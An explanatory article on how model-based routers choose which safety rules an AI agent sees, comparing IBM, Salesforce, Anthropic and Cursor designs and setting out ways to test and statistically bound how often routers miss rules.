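# How reliable are model-based routers that decide which safety rules an AI agent sees?

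## How a router decides which rules an agent sees

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions. It might search a file store, read the results, then write and send an email, choosing each step based on the one before. The model retains nothing between steps, so before each one, ordinary software assembles the text it works from: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, descriptions of the available tools, and the results of earlier actions. Engineers call this text the agent's context, and the most text the model can take in at once is its context window. The developer's standing instructions usually come first, in the system prompt. Many of them are rules, such as "ask before deleting anything", "quote prices in euros" or "keep customer data out of public documents".

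An agent with few rules can keep all of them in its context all the time. An agent with many rules often receives only some of them at a time, chosen by a router, which may be a model, a classifier or a search system. If the router leaves out a rule that governs what the agent is about to do, the agent acts on its training and whatever other text it has. The damage is small if the missing rule is about letter formatting, but it may be large if the rule is safety-critical, meaning that breaching it could cause serious or irreversible harm.

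Suppose an office agent has 200 rules on subjects ranging from travel bookings to the tone of letters, and one of them forbids emailing contracts outside the company. An employee writes, "Can you get the Hartley draft over to Dana before lunch?" The Hartley draft is a supply contract, and Dana works for the supplier. The rule applies, but the request doesn't contain the words "contract" or "email", and nothing in it shows that Dana works outside the company. How the designers deliver rules determines whether the agent has this one in its context when it sends the message.

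### The case against showing everything

The most obvious reason to show an agent only some of the rules is to save money. If the 200 rules average 150 words each, including definitions and exceptions, they total 30,000 words, or about 40,000 tokens (the word fragments that model providers charge for). The software resends the rules at every step, so an eight-step task uses about 320,000 tokens on rules, nearly all of them unrelated to the task. Caching, which lets a provider reuse its processing of an unchanged opening text, reduces the bill but doesn't eliminate it.

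Length is less of a constraint than it used to be. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a context window of 200,000 or a million tokens, according to the company's documentation. The office agent's rules would fill 20% of the smaller window and 4% of the larger.

That leaves distraction, which vendors now emphasize. Kharrat and van Leuken, two product directors at the software company Salesforce, write that "the agent forgets rule A because it's looking at rule Z" and recommend giving an agent between five and ten instructions at a time. Anthropic advises programmers to keep the file of permanent instructions under 200 lines, because agents follow longer files less well. It has also shortened its own instructions for Claude Code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic explained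 the cut by saying that more instructions no longer automatically improve the newest models' results.

These are rules of thumb from people who build the products. Kharrat and van Leuken derive theirs from the general characteristics of language models and cite no experiment. They are also reasons not to show an agent 200 rules, and they don't apply to showing it only the contract rule, which in its shortest form is one sentence of perhaps 20 tokens. But every department can make the same argument for its own rule. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*, a guide to the tool's kinds of instruction, describes how a shared file grows when each team adds its own lines and nobody deletes any.

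### Four ways for a rule to reach the agent

An always-on rule stays in context at every step, so it needs no routing decision and a router can't miss it. But it takes up context space and may leave the agent with less attention for other rules.

Fixed code can also load a rule when something exact, such as a file path, a tool name or a stored value, meets a condition that a programmer wrote. Kharrat and van Leuken give an example from lending. If a customer's credit score is below 600, the agent receives only text about debt counselling, and the instructions for raising a credit limit never enter its context. Such code does the same thing every time, and a tester can check its cases one by one. But the condition is only a proxy for what the designer cares about. If the contract rule loads whenever the agent opens a file in the legal department's folder, it will not load for a Hartley draft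 that someone saved to the desktop. Tying the rule to the email tool works better, since every email passes through that tool whatever the attachment. The rule then also loads for many harmless messages, which adds a few tokens to the context each time.

A language model can also choose the rules. It reads a short description of each rule, or of the condition under which the rule applies, and picks the ones that seem to fit. Either a separate model call does this before the agent runs, or the agent does it itself. Agent Skills, a file format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025, leaves the choice to the agent. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a folder built around an instruction file, which the agent opens when it judges the skill relevant to the request; several dozen products have adopted the format, including GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's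 Codex. Until it opens the file, the agent has only the skill's name and description in context, an approach designers call progressive disclosure. Anthropic estimates that the name and description take up about 100 tokens per skill, so 200 skills would use about 20,000 tokens before the agent opened any of them. Loading only the description saves many tokens when a skill runs to several pages, but wastes them on a one-sentence prohibition, which is shorter than its description. A designer might as well write such a prohibition into the description, where the agent always has it.

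Finally, a search system can find the rule. The company stores its policies as documents. The software turns the user's request or the agent's question into a query and adds the few passages that match best to the agent's context. Keyword search looks for the same words, semantic search compares meanings, and many systems combine the two. Kharrat and van Leuken recommend this method for policies that already exist as articles. In their example, a recruitment site lets only certain premium members change their profile picture. The site's agent has general instructions to look up the policy whenever someone asks for an account change and not to answer if no applicable policy turns up. The agent sees the right rule only if it recognises the request as an account change and the search returns the right article. The instruction not to answer covers an empty result, but it gives much less protection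 when the search returns a plausible article about something else.

### IBM: a router that reads only the conversation

In IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, a platform on which companies build agents, conditional rules are called "guidelines". Every user message and every tool result triggers two model calls. In the first, a model selects the guidelines that apply. It receives the last 20 messages of the conversation and the list of guideline conditions, but no tool definitions, stored variables or agent instructions. The software then adds the matching guidelines to the system prompt, after the agent's instructions and with wording that gives them priority. In the second call, the agent's model receives the full context. The agent's responses don't trigger a new selection.

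If the contract rule's condition is "the agent is about to email a contract to someone outside the company", the selection model has no good reason to pick it when the employee's Hartley request arrives, because it has only one sentence about a draft and a person named Dana to compare with 200 conditions. The agent then searches the file store and finds a supply agreement, which triggers another selection. If the conversation history includes tool results, as the design suggests, the selection model can now tell that the draft is a contract, but not where Dana works or that the agent means to use email. A directory lookup would add Dana's address and trigger a further selection, probably the first with a fair chance of picking the rule. But many email tools look up names themselves. With one of those, the agent skips the directory lookup and sends the email, and no selection runs between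 its decision to send and the sending.

The 20-message limit can cause the selection model to get even a clear case wrong. If the employee mentioned at the start of a long conversation that the Hartley draft was a contract, the selection model may no longer receive that message by the time the request comes, while the agent's model can still use it.

IBM acknowledges most of this. Its documentation warns that when a condition refers to a tool or a variable, the selection model has to guess, which makes selection slow and unreliable. No later step reconciles the selection model's reading of a request with that of the agent's model. In IBM's example, a user writes "I need this done ASAP". The selection model matches a guideline for urgent cases, but the agent's model, which has the full context, identifies a routine request for documentation. The router has then loaded a rule that does not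 apply, a false load, and given it priority over the ordinary instructions. The agent can see that rule and might discount it, but if the router leaves out a guideline the agent needs, the agent has no sign that anything is missing.

The extra calls also add time and expense. For a conversation with five user messages and three tool calls, IBM counts 16 model calls, compared with 8 for an agent without guidelines. IBM's checklist for developers puts the overhead at about 40 percent, which is hard to reconcile with twice as many calls. IBM advises using guidelines only where the condition is clear from the text of the conversation, and putting behaviour that always applies in the agent's instructions. By that test, the contract rule should not be a guideline.

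### Salesforce: one set of rules at a time

Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, routes in larger units. As Kharrat and van Leuken describe it, the developer divides the agent's work into subagents (called topics until a renaming that began in April 2026), each with a name, a classification description, a set of instructions and the actions it may take. The router compares each user message with the names and classification descriptions of all the subagents. It also has the conversation history, including the agent's past actions and their outcomes, which is more context than IBM guarantees for its selection model. The router picks exactly one subagent. The model then receives that subagent's instructions and carries out as many actions as the request needs.

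A subagent's instructions do not affect whether the router picks it, so adding the contract rule to a subagent without changing its description does not make the router more likely to pick that subagent when a contract is at stake. The router can also pick a subagent that fits poorly. A hidden "Off Topic" subagent exists for messages that match nothing, but in Kharrat and van Leuken's example, a question about a watch's warranty goes to Order Management as the most probable choice, although none of the subagents clearly covers it. Their rules of thumb allow at most ten subagents with at most ten instructions each, or 100 rules, which is half as many as the office agent has.

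The rules of two subagents can apply to the same request. Suppose the office agent has a Contracts subagent, which holds the contract rule, and a Correspondence subagent, which holds the rules on tone, signatures and attachments. The Hartley request involves both. The router will probably choose Correspondence, since the employee wants something sent, and the agent then won't see the contract rule.

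Passing through both subagents does not give the agent both sets of rules at once. A developer can script a transition in Agentforce so that the agent finds the draft under Contracts and then moves to Correspondence to send it. But according to Salesforce's *Agent Script Flow of Control*, the software discards the first subagent's prompt instructions at the transition, and the final prompt contains only the second's. The agent would therefore have the contract rule while it looked for the file but not while it wrote the email. Control does not return to the first subagent, and the user's next message starts again at the router.

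One remedy is to copy the rule into every subagent that can send anything and keep the copies in step, but it is better to write it into the instructions for the whole agent. Kharrat and van Leuken list such global instructions as a planned feature, but Salesforce's developer page *Agent Script Pattern* shows that they now exist and that every subagent inherits them by default. This solves much of the problem, but a subagent can also have its own system block, which replaces the agent-level text. Salesforce suggests using these overrides to resolve conflicts between instructions and to give subagents different tones. In its example, an event-planning agent has a general ban on suggesting alcohol for children's parties, and a subagent for a baby's first birthday replaces the ban so that it can propose champagne for the adults. A colleague who wanted Correspondence to sound warmer could remove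 the contract rule from that subagent in the same way, without ever having looked at the rule.

Still, this failure is easier to manage than a router's misjudgement. The override sits in a file, it has the same effect in every conversation, and a short script could check each system block for the missing sentence before the agent goes live.

### Claude: a fixed core with additions

Anthropic's prompt for its Claude chat apps includes the most serious rules whatever the user asks about, so a router doesn't decide whether the model sees them. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, contains standing rules against sexual content involving minors, help with weapons and work on malicious code.

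Some always-on rules apply only under certain conditions. For example, a passage on medicine doses applies only when someone says the medicine is for a child, but the full passage is always in the prompt. The designer can include a conditional rule every time instead of routing it, and let the model use the whole conversation to decide whether it applies.

On top of this core, Anthropic may send any of six reminders when a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) fires or some other condition holds. One is cyber_warning. Another, long_conversation_reminder, helps the model keep to its instructions in long chats and goes at the end of the user's message. According to the prompt, Anthropic will never send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions. The immediate purpose of this assurance is to guard against users who forge such messages, but it also means that when the classifier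 misses a case, the conversation loses only an extra warning and keeps the core rules. The office agent could work the same way, with the contract rule always in context and a classifier that adds a sharper reminder when an attachment looks like a contract.

Some evidence suggests that standing rules improve safety beyond what training alone achieves. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the chat app's system prompt improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, compared with running the model without a system prompt. The tests compared the whole prompt with no prompt, so they don't measure the effect of leaving out a single rule.

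The published text covers only part of Anthropic's practice. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of the prompt for each current model and uses it in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and updates to these prompts do not apply to developers who access the models directly. The programmer Willison (2026) regrets that the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agents for programming and office work, are not public either. The layered design is therefore publicly documented only for a chat app.

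### Choosing rules and choosing models

Much of the AI industry uses "router" to mean a system that sends each request to one of several models, often to save money on easy questions. Choosing which rules a model sees is a different decision, though the two can look alike from outside. The Opus 5 prompt describes an example of model routing, in which safeguards on Anthropic's more capable Fable models pass queries on some sensitive topics to Opus 5. Anthropic says these safeguards trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. If they fail to trigger, a more capable model answers a risky question, whereas a rule router's failure leaves the same model answering without an instruction it needed.

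A router's choice of subagent can determine both the rules an agent sees and the model it runs on. Salesforce's *Configure Models in Agent Script* shows how to assign a model to an individual subagent, so when the Agentforce router picks Correspondence over Contracts, the model may change along with the rules. Anyone testing such an agent would have to separate the two effects, since a bad answer could come from a weaker model or a missing rule.

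### Coding tools: the author picks the route

Coding agents make the routes unusually easy to inspect, because the person who writes a rule also sets how it loads. Cursor's *Rules*, the documentation of a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code draw much the same lines:

| When the rule loads | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| In every session | A rule set to "Always Apply" | The project's main CLAUDE.md file, and rules without a path |
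| When a file matches a pattern | A rule with a file pattern | Rules with a path, and CLAUDE.md files in subfolders |
| When the agent judges it relevant | A rule with a description and no pattern | Skills |
| When a person calls for it | A rule with neither | Skills, by typed command |

Small mistakes in these settings can move a rule from one row to another. In Cursor, a rule missing both its description and its pattern loads only when a user mentions it by name, and the editor ignores a rule file with the wrong extension. In Claude Code, an unreadable header is much less harmful to a safety-critical rule than a mistyped path. If the software cannot parse a rule file's header, it loads the rule as though it had no path, which makes it always-on. If the header is sound but a path in it contains a stray square bracket, that path matches nothing, and a rule with no other path never loads.

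Path triggers also suit some rules better than others. Claude Code loads a path-scoped rule when the agent reads, writes or edits a matching file, which works well for a rule about editing database files. It works less well for the contract rule, which is about sending, because an agent can attach a file to an email without opening it.

An agent that chooses rules by their descriptions needs to see those descriptions. In the Cursor forum thread *Skill descriptions are truncated in initial agent context*, a user found skill descriptions cut off at 80 characters in one setting and missing in another. A reply said Cursor does this on purpose. When a long list of skills would leave too little room for the code and the conversation, the software first shortens the descriptions. If the list is still too long, it gives only file paths. An agent with 200 skills might then have to guess from a file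 name that one of them concerns contracts, while whoever wrote that skill would still see a good description in the file. Researchers have also measured how often models choose wrongly even with the full descriptions in view. Rules can also drop out later in a session, when the software shortens a long context.

Neither company treats a rule in an agent's context as a guarantee that the agent will follow it. Cursor supports mandatory rules for whole teams but cautions that "AI guidance should not be your only security control." Anthropic describes instruction files as context rather than enforcement. For things that must never happen, it recommends permission settings or a hook, which is a command that the software runs at a fixed point, such as just before the agent uses a tool. For the office agent, a hook could be a few lines of code that check the recipients and attachments of each outgoing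 email and block the Hartley draft, whether or not the agent had seen the contract rule.

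## Defining a missed rule and testing for it

A rule can be in the company's files, and can have been in the agent's context an hour earlier, but still be missing when the agent sends an email. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines a property called policy-carriage integrity, which depends only on what the model sees just before it acts. A system has this property if every applicable rule is present, sound and correctly bound at that point. A rule is sound if the wording the model sees permits nothing that the original forbids. It is correctly bound if it still covers the same people, objects, actions and conditions.

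Each part of the definition can fail for the contract rule. Suppose the router loads the rule when the employee asks about a contract with a firm called Barlow. By the time the Hartley request arrives, the conversation has grown so long that the software has to shorten it. Eviction happens if the software deletes the oldest messages and the rule goes with them. Semantic weakening happens if it writes a summary that turns "do not email contracts outside the company" into "take care when sending contracts", because the agent could then carefully send Dana the draft. Misbinding keeps the prohibition intact but attaches it to the wrong thing. For example, the summary might read "Barlow contract: do not email outside the company", and the agent would not apply it to the Hartley contract.

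A summary can also make a rule stricter. "Never email attachments" would block the draft, but it would also block harmless attachments like the canteen menu. Santos-Grueiro counts this separately, as a loss of usefulness.

A router can also fail to select the rule. *Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure in software that checks actions against written policies. If one policy permits an action and another forbids it, but the selector gives the checking program only the first, the program correctly answers, based on that policy, that the action is allowed. More testing of that program would find nothing wrong with it. The paper's remedy is to establish which rules are required without looking at which ones the system loaded, then compare the two. A test that treats the router's own selection as the list of applicable rules will give any router a perfect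 score. If the independent list omits a rule, the comparison cannot show that the router missed it.

In each of these failures, the agent lacks the prohibition when it writes to Dana, so a strict test counts them all as misses. The tester should still record which failure occurred, because a better router helps only when the rule was never selected. Eviction, weakening and misbinding come from the software that shortens the context.

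### Rules for an action the agent has not yet chosen

When the software assembles the context, nobody knows what the agent will do next. After the Hartley request, the agent might search the file store, ask the employee a question, email the draft or share a link to it. Santos-Grueiro's solution is to over-approximate by having the software load every rule that would govern any action the agent could take with its current tools. Since the email tool is available, the contract rule belongs in the context from the first step, whatever words the employee used.

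Loading the union makes the context larger. Most of its rules will not apply to the action the agent ends up taking, so they are false loads, and for an agent with many tools the union could approach the full list of 200. A designer can shrink it by withholding tools, since an agent that cannot send email while it searches does not need the sending rules until later. Santos-Grueiro also wants the software to check, before the model runs, that the whole set fits in the space reserved for rules, and to stop if it doesn't fit instead of silently dropping rules.

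Once the agent proposes a specific email, with a recipient and an attachment, the tester knows exactly which rules apply. The tester then has two lists for each step, the union and this exact set. If the router omits a rule in the union, it selected too few rules, even if the omission could not have caused harm on that occasion. Omitting a rule in the exact set is a miss in the full sense, because the agent was about to do what the rule governs.

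### Recall for one rule and for the complete set

A rule's recall is the number of steps at which it applied and was in context, divided by the number of steps at which it applied. If the contract rule applied at 50 steps and was in context at 49 of them, its recall is 98% and its miss rate is 2%. Complete-set recall is the share of steps at which the context held every applicable rule.

The chance that the router supplies every applicable rule can be much lower than its recall on each one. Suppose five rules apply to the Hartley email, covering contracts, customer data, attachments, signatures and tone, and the router has 98% recall on each. If its errors are independent, the chance that all five are present is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so the agent would handle roughly one such email in ten with at least one rule missing. If the misses never coincided, the chance would still be 90%, and if they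 always coincided, it would be 98%. The tester has to measure where a real router falls in that range.

Tool search, in which software picks the tools an agent will see, often finds some of the tools a request needs but not all of them. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) tested four search methods on ToolRet, a public collection of 7,961 requests labelled with the tools they need. On requests that needed two or more tools, the methods found between 53% and 61% of the needed tools on average, but the complete set for only 29% to 38% of requests. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Arcade, a company that sells a tool-search system. An agent has to find an issue in a project tracker and then edit it. A search that returns only the editing tool has a recall of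 50%, but the agent can't do the task. A missing rule can be harder to notice than a missing tool, because the agent may still finish the job.

Averages can hide the misses that matter most. Plain accuracy is the worst measure because it also counts every irrelevant rule the router leaves out as a correct decision. If 5 of the 200 rules apply, a router that loads nothing is right about the other 195 and so is 97.5% accurate. Recall avoids that problem, but recall pooled across all rules still depends mostly on the common ones. If a test includes 10,000 instances of a rule applying, and only 20 of them involve the contract rule, a router could miss the contract rule every time and still have a recall of 99.8%.

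Published results show the same effect. One method Zhang tested found the complete set of tools for 51% of all requests. The rate was 67% for requests that needed one tool, 30% for those that needed more than one, and 13% for those that needed four or more. In *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) searched for the rule governing each decision by an airline's customer-service agent. The right rule was among the top five results in half of the cases that called for a refusal, 5% of those that called for a further check, and none of those where the agent could go ahead. A tester should therefore report recall separately for each safety-critical rule, along with the number of cases tested.

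### Writing the test cases

The tester first needs a record of which rules apply at each step of each task, made without seeing the router's choices. Code can produce part of this record. *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* (2026) describes a test in which code worked out the skills needed at each of 954 decision points from the software interfaces called there. For the office agent, code could mark the rules on sending email as applicable whenever the agent calls the email tool. But this kind of code can't tell whether an attachment is a contract, so people have to label those cases. The paper's coverage score is too lenient for safety rules because it counts a step as covered if just one suitable skill is among the top three.

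Labelling by hand which rules a task needs takes several rounds of work. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu et al., 2026) contains 240 problems on subjects such as tax, procurement and cybersecurity, each with a list of the rules needed to solve it. Experts checked the rules and scenarios during construction. But when two annotators reviewed the finished problems, the listed rules supported the answer in only 82.5% of them, and the team had to revise the rest. A company labelling its own rules for the first time has no reason to expect a higher pass rate.

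Many of the test requests should not name the hazard. If every request contains the words "email" and "contract", a router that matches keywords will do well in the test and miss the Hartley request. *OSGuard* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate a computer, offers a good way to build such cases. It keeps the user's instruction unchanged and alters the environment to add a safety constraint, while leaving a safe way to complete the task. The office agent could get the same Hartley request in two environments, one where Dana is a colleague and one where Dana works for the supplier. A router that reads only the request would have to load the rule in both to get both right.

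The version with the colleague matters too, because a router that loads every rule never misses one. Cases where the rule does not apply reveal false loads. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) uses 60 violations and 60 safe cases, and includes a case only if at least two of three annotators agree on it. Its violations depend on facts that appear nowhere in the text the model sees, so a router working from that text could not recognise the hazard and could only load the rule as a precaution. The tester should therefore mark such cases and report them separately. They show where the system needs another source of information, such as a directory lookup before each email.

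In other test cases, the hazard should appear partway through the task. For example, an employee might ask the agent to collect everything on Hartley and send it to Dana, and the third file is a contract. The label for the first step may then differ from the label for the fifth, but a router that runs only when the user sends a message will have chosen rules just once, before the contract appeared. Rules with narrow conditions also need their own test cases. In RuleTrek's cybersecurity problems, models often found the general requirement but overlooked the specific control that applied, such as one on remote access.

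### Running each task with and without the rules

Recall measures whether the rules reached the agent. To find out whether missing rules change what the agent does, the tester also runs the same tasks in three versions that differ only in the rules supplied: the correct rules, the router's selection, and no routed rules.

Suppose that in 200 tasks the agent breaks the contract rule 4 times with the correct rules, 10 times with the router's selection and 60 times with no rules. The 4 violations would remain even with a perfect router, so preventing them would take a clearer rule or a different safeguard. Routing accounts for roughly 6 more. Because the agent breaks the rule much more often without it, these tasks can detect a missing rule. If the agent had broken the rule only 5 times without it, its behaviour would reveal almost nothing about the router, however many rules the router missed.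 This happened in Santos-Grueiro's trial, where the rule was missing or damaged in 20 of 90 runs but none of the 90 produced an unsafe proposal.

Testers can easily skip the version with the correct rules, but without it they may blame the router for failures it didn't cause. The best model on RuleTrek scored 60% when it was given the correct rules and 55% when it had to find them, so most of its shortfall remained even when it didn't have to find the rules.

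Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein added a fourth version with a random wrong rule. They trained a small classifier to decide whether the airline's agent could go ahead, had to check something first, or had to refuse, and scored it from 0 to 1, weighting the three decisions equally. It scored 0.60 with the correct rule, 0.58 with the top search result, 0.32 with a random wrong rule and 0.21 with no rule. The classifier did about as well with the top search result as with the correct rule, even though that result was the correct rule only 7% of the time. Recall alone would have made the search look nearly useless.

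That is a reason to measure decisions as well as recall, but it is only weak evidence that low recall is harmless. The test had 85 decision points from 15 tasks, and its margin of error allows for a true loss of 0.23. An annotator also judged that in 59 of the 79 cases where the search returned something else, it returned a rule that didn't apply. That rule may have helped because it resembled the situation, but this is little reassurance when the missing rule is a prohibition. The random rule is still worth including because it separates the effect of the right rule from the effect of having any rule at all.

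Comparing the runs in which the router loaded the contract rule with those in which it didn't gives a biased estimate of the rule's effect, even though it saves money by requiring only the routed version. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers test tools and skills, explains why. The router is likely to load the rule in the clear cases, where the agent would have behaved better anyway. Pairing each run that loaded the rule with a run of the same task without it removes the difference in difficulty between tasks, but not all of the bias. Zhang imagines a skill with no effect, on tasks where every run has a 50% chance of success. If the agent happens to load the skill only in the runs that succeed, those runs have a success rate of 100%, against 50% for independent runs without the skill, so the skill appears to add 50 percentage points. The tester avoids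 this bias by deciding in advance which rules each run gets and comparing all the runs.

### Logs, repeated runs and retests

A log of each step should show which rules applied and which ones the model could see. Santos-Grueiro proposes recording both lists, along with a hash of each rule, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes at all. An applicable rule's identifier missing from the list of visible rules suggests eviction or a failed selection, while a changed hash suggests rewriting. For agents that open rule files themselves, Zhang's review distinguishes between skills whose names the agent could see, skills whose full text entered the context, and skills the agent followed. Only the second counts as loading the rule.

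The log should also include the router's input. In Arcade's tests, the first searches across all sessions missed 24 needed tools in total. Only one of those misses was a recommendation error. Most of the others happened because the agent had divided up the task in a way that never led it to ask for the tool. If the log had contained only search results, these would have looked like search errors.

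One run per task isn't enough, because a model can respond differently to the same input. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested how consistently a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmful requests. A single run matched the majority verdict of 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and three runs raised this to 95%. But a majority vote is too lenient for a safety-critical rule. An agent that emails the contract in one run out of ten would pass a majority vote over five runs 99% of the time. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary requests with risky consequences, counts a task as safe only if all five attempts are free of violations. The same agent would pass that test 59% of the time.

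A small number of runs is also a poor guide to the rules' effect on individual tasks. If the agent succeeds half the time whether or not it sees the rules, three runs with them and three without will make the rules look harmful on about 34% of tasks, according to Zhang's review. Testing more tasks doesn't reduce that percentage. The comparison across all tasks is sound, but a list of tasks where the rules seemed to do harm may be mostly noise.

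Any change to the model, a description or the rule list calls for a new test. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to pick safety policies from short descriptions. The model picked the reference policy about 99.4% of the time from a library of 10 and 97.1% from a library of 50, so the miss rate rose almost fivefold, from about 0.6% to 2.9%. Adding a rule can therefore make the router more likely to miss an old one that nobody has edited. In an editor such as Cursor, which shortens skill descriptions when the list gets too long, a new rule can also change the text the agent chooses from.

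### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the router misses the contract rule with probability p each time the rule applies. The chance of no misses in n independent trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance equals 5%, because any higher miss rate would make a test with no misses even less likely. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is above about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models.

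If 300 trials produce no misses, they support a claim that the miss rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 support a claim of below about 0.1%. With one miss in n trials, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 473 trials to support the 1% claim. A tester who corrects the description after a miss needs to test the new version on fresh cases. Running the same 300 again doesn't restore the original claim, because the tester has now fitted the router to those cases.

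A trial here is an occasion on which the contract rule applies. If the office agent completes 3,000 varied tasks but the rule applies in only 15 of them, a record with no misses puts the upper bound on that rule's miss rate at about 18%. General test sets leave many behaviours untested. *Skill Coverage* (2026) reports that runs of SkillsBench, a set of tasks for agents with skills, exercised on average only 39% to 46% of the behaviours that the skills' instructions described. A company with 40 safety-critical rules would need 12,000 cases, 300 per rule, to support a bound of 1% for each. If there were no misses in any of them, the average miss rate across the rules would be below about 0.025%, though any one rule could still be near 1%. Adding the 40 separate bounds would give a needlessly alarming 40%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds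 makes them more pessimistic than the 5% level implies.

The trials must also be independent. Running 30 tasks ten times each produces 300 results, but if the router treats each task the same way every time, they count as only 30 trials and the bound is about 10%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) objects for this reason to counting repeated attempts at one task as separate trials. It also notes that a reported rate of 0%, without the number of trials or the rounding, doesn't establish that there were no failures. Light rewordings of one request have the same weakness as repeated runs. Repetition is useful for finding unstable behaviour, but the bound should be calculated from the number of distinct cases.

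Even 3,000 independent trials reveal little about how reliable a router will be at work if the requests there differ from those in the test. Kaur requires a test to resemble real use and its results to hold beyond the particular examples in it, and more trials of the same kind can't meet either condition. If most test requests mention a contract but most employees write "the Hartley draft", the bound applies only to the test requests. Drawing cases from real traffic helps, but the rarest hazards may not appear there, so the tester has to write cases for them and report those results separately.

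Labelling errors can distort a test's result more than a small sample does. Suppose the labellers overlook the contract rule in 2% of the cases where it applies, and the router misses the same obscure cases. The test doesn't count these cases towards that rule, so it can show no misses in 3,000 trials while the true miss rate is about 2%. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public tests of decisions based on written rules and found several kinds of error. In one tax test, the program that produced the reference answers left out one step of the rules, and restoring it changed 27 of 300 answers. Another test contained 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels.

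Xiao and Cai also found faults in the scoring. One office task required the agent to tell managers whether their budgets were sufficient, and the scorer gave full marks to replies that said the opposite of the truth, as long as the totals were right. The scorer for a question-answering test ignored any question the system had not answered. A router test would have the same fault if it dropped runs in which the router timed out, since the agent may have continued those runs without any routed rules.

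## How often a model fails to pick the right rule from a list

Suppose the company turns each of its 200 rules into a skill, so that the office agent sees only their names and descriptions when it starts a task. It will read the contract rule only if it decides to open that file. Researchers have measured how often agents get such decisions right, but most of their tests use task instructions, such as how to read a PDF file or calculate a patient's kidney function, and they seldom use safety rules. Because of this difference, the published figures probably overstate how often agents would open the right safety rule.

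Miss rates measured on task skills are more likely to understate than overstate the miss rates for safety rules that are too long to fit in their descriptions. None of the studies here compares the two directly. An agent opens a skill because it expects the skill to help. PDF instructions help an agent that has to read a PDF, but the contract rule doesn't help an agent that already knows how to send an email. A missed rule is also harder to notice. An agent without the PDF skill may get stuck or return a garbled table, while one without the contract rule still finishes the job. A prohibition short enough to fit in its description doesn't depend on the agent opening a file.

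### Recognising a skill and opening it while working

*SKILLBROWSER* (Ye, Jiang and Guo, 2026) varied the number of skill descriptions in an agent's context and kept the tasks, the model and the needed skill the same. On medical calculations, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, loaded the needed skill 76.1% of the time with 4 descriptions and 48.7% with 32, and its accuracy fell from 68.6% to 58.6%. On questions that call for a theorem, Qwen3.6-Plus, a stronger model, loaded the needed skill 71.2% of the time with 4 descriptions and 7.1% with 512.

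A separate table in the same paper appears to contradict this. With 16 descriptions, the two models loaded the needed skill between 92.6% and 100% of the time across five sets of tasks, and Qwen3-8B scored 100% on the medical calculations. Yet in the test with growing lists, Qwen3-8B's rate on those calculations was already 76.1% with 4 descriptions and fell further as the list grew. The two figures must measure different things, although the paper calls both "Gold Load" and doesn't explain the gap. Its wording suggests that the falling rates come from agents that were solving a task and could choose whether to open a skill, while the near-perfect rates measure how well a model identifies the right skill among the candidates it was given.

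*Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) compares how models choose skills while working on a task with how they choose when that is their only job. It uses 82 tasks from SkillsBench, each with a known set of needed skills, and adds as many as 1,000 irrelevant ones. In the first test, three open models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) worked on the tasks and could open any skills they chose. In the second, the same models saw the same lists but only had to choose up to five skills.

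| Irrelevant skills added | Needed skills opened while working | Needed skills chosen when choosing was the only job | Working runs that opened no skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 98.4% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 91.5% | 12.7% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 88.7% | 27.3% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 73.9% | 51.6% |

Working agents left about a quarter of the skills unopened even when they needed every skill on the list. As the list grew, they more often opened none. They seldom opened the wrong ones. With 1,000 irrelevant skills available, they opened a skill the task didn't need in only about 7% of runs. Someone who checks a router's logs for irrelevant rules would therefore find few errors. With 200 rules, the office agent falls between the last two rows of the table.

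Liu and colleagues repeated the test on 37 of the tasks with three proprietary models. As the number of irrelevant skills rose from zero to 1,000, the share of needed skills opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 77.4% to 43.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 76.2% to 49.3% for GPT-5.4. Claude's success rate, which counted a task as solved if any of three attempts worked, fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%, even though Claude left most of the needed skills unopened. So when the model is strong, even missing task skills can go unnoticed by a company that judges its router by completed tasks.

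### Why agents leave the list alone

Agents seem to miss the skills they need because the list contains many other readable descriptions that might apply. The length of the list is not the main cause. On ten tasks with 1,000 irrelevant skills, Liu and colleagues replaced the irrelevant names, descriptions and file locations with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. Agents then opened 63.9% of the skills they needed, up from 18.6%, compared with 73.5% when there were no irrelevant skills. With only the descriptions hidden, they opened 63.3%, though that figure comes from a single run per task and model.

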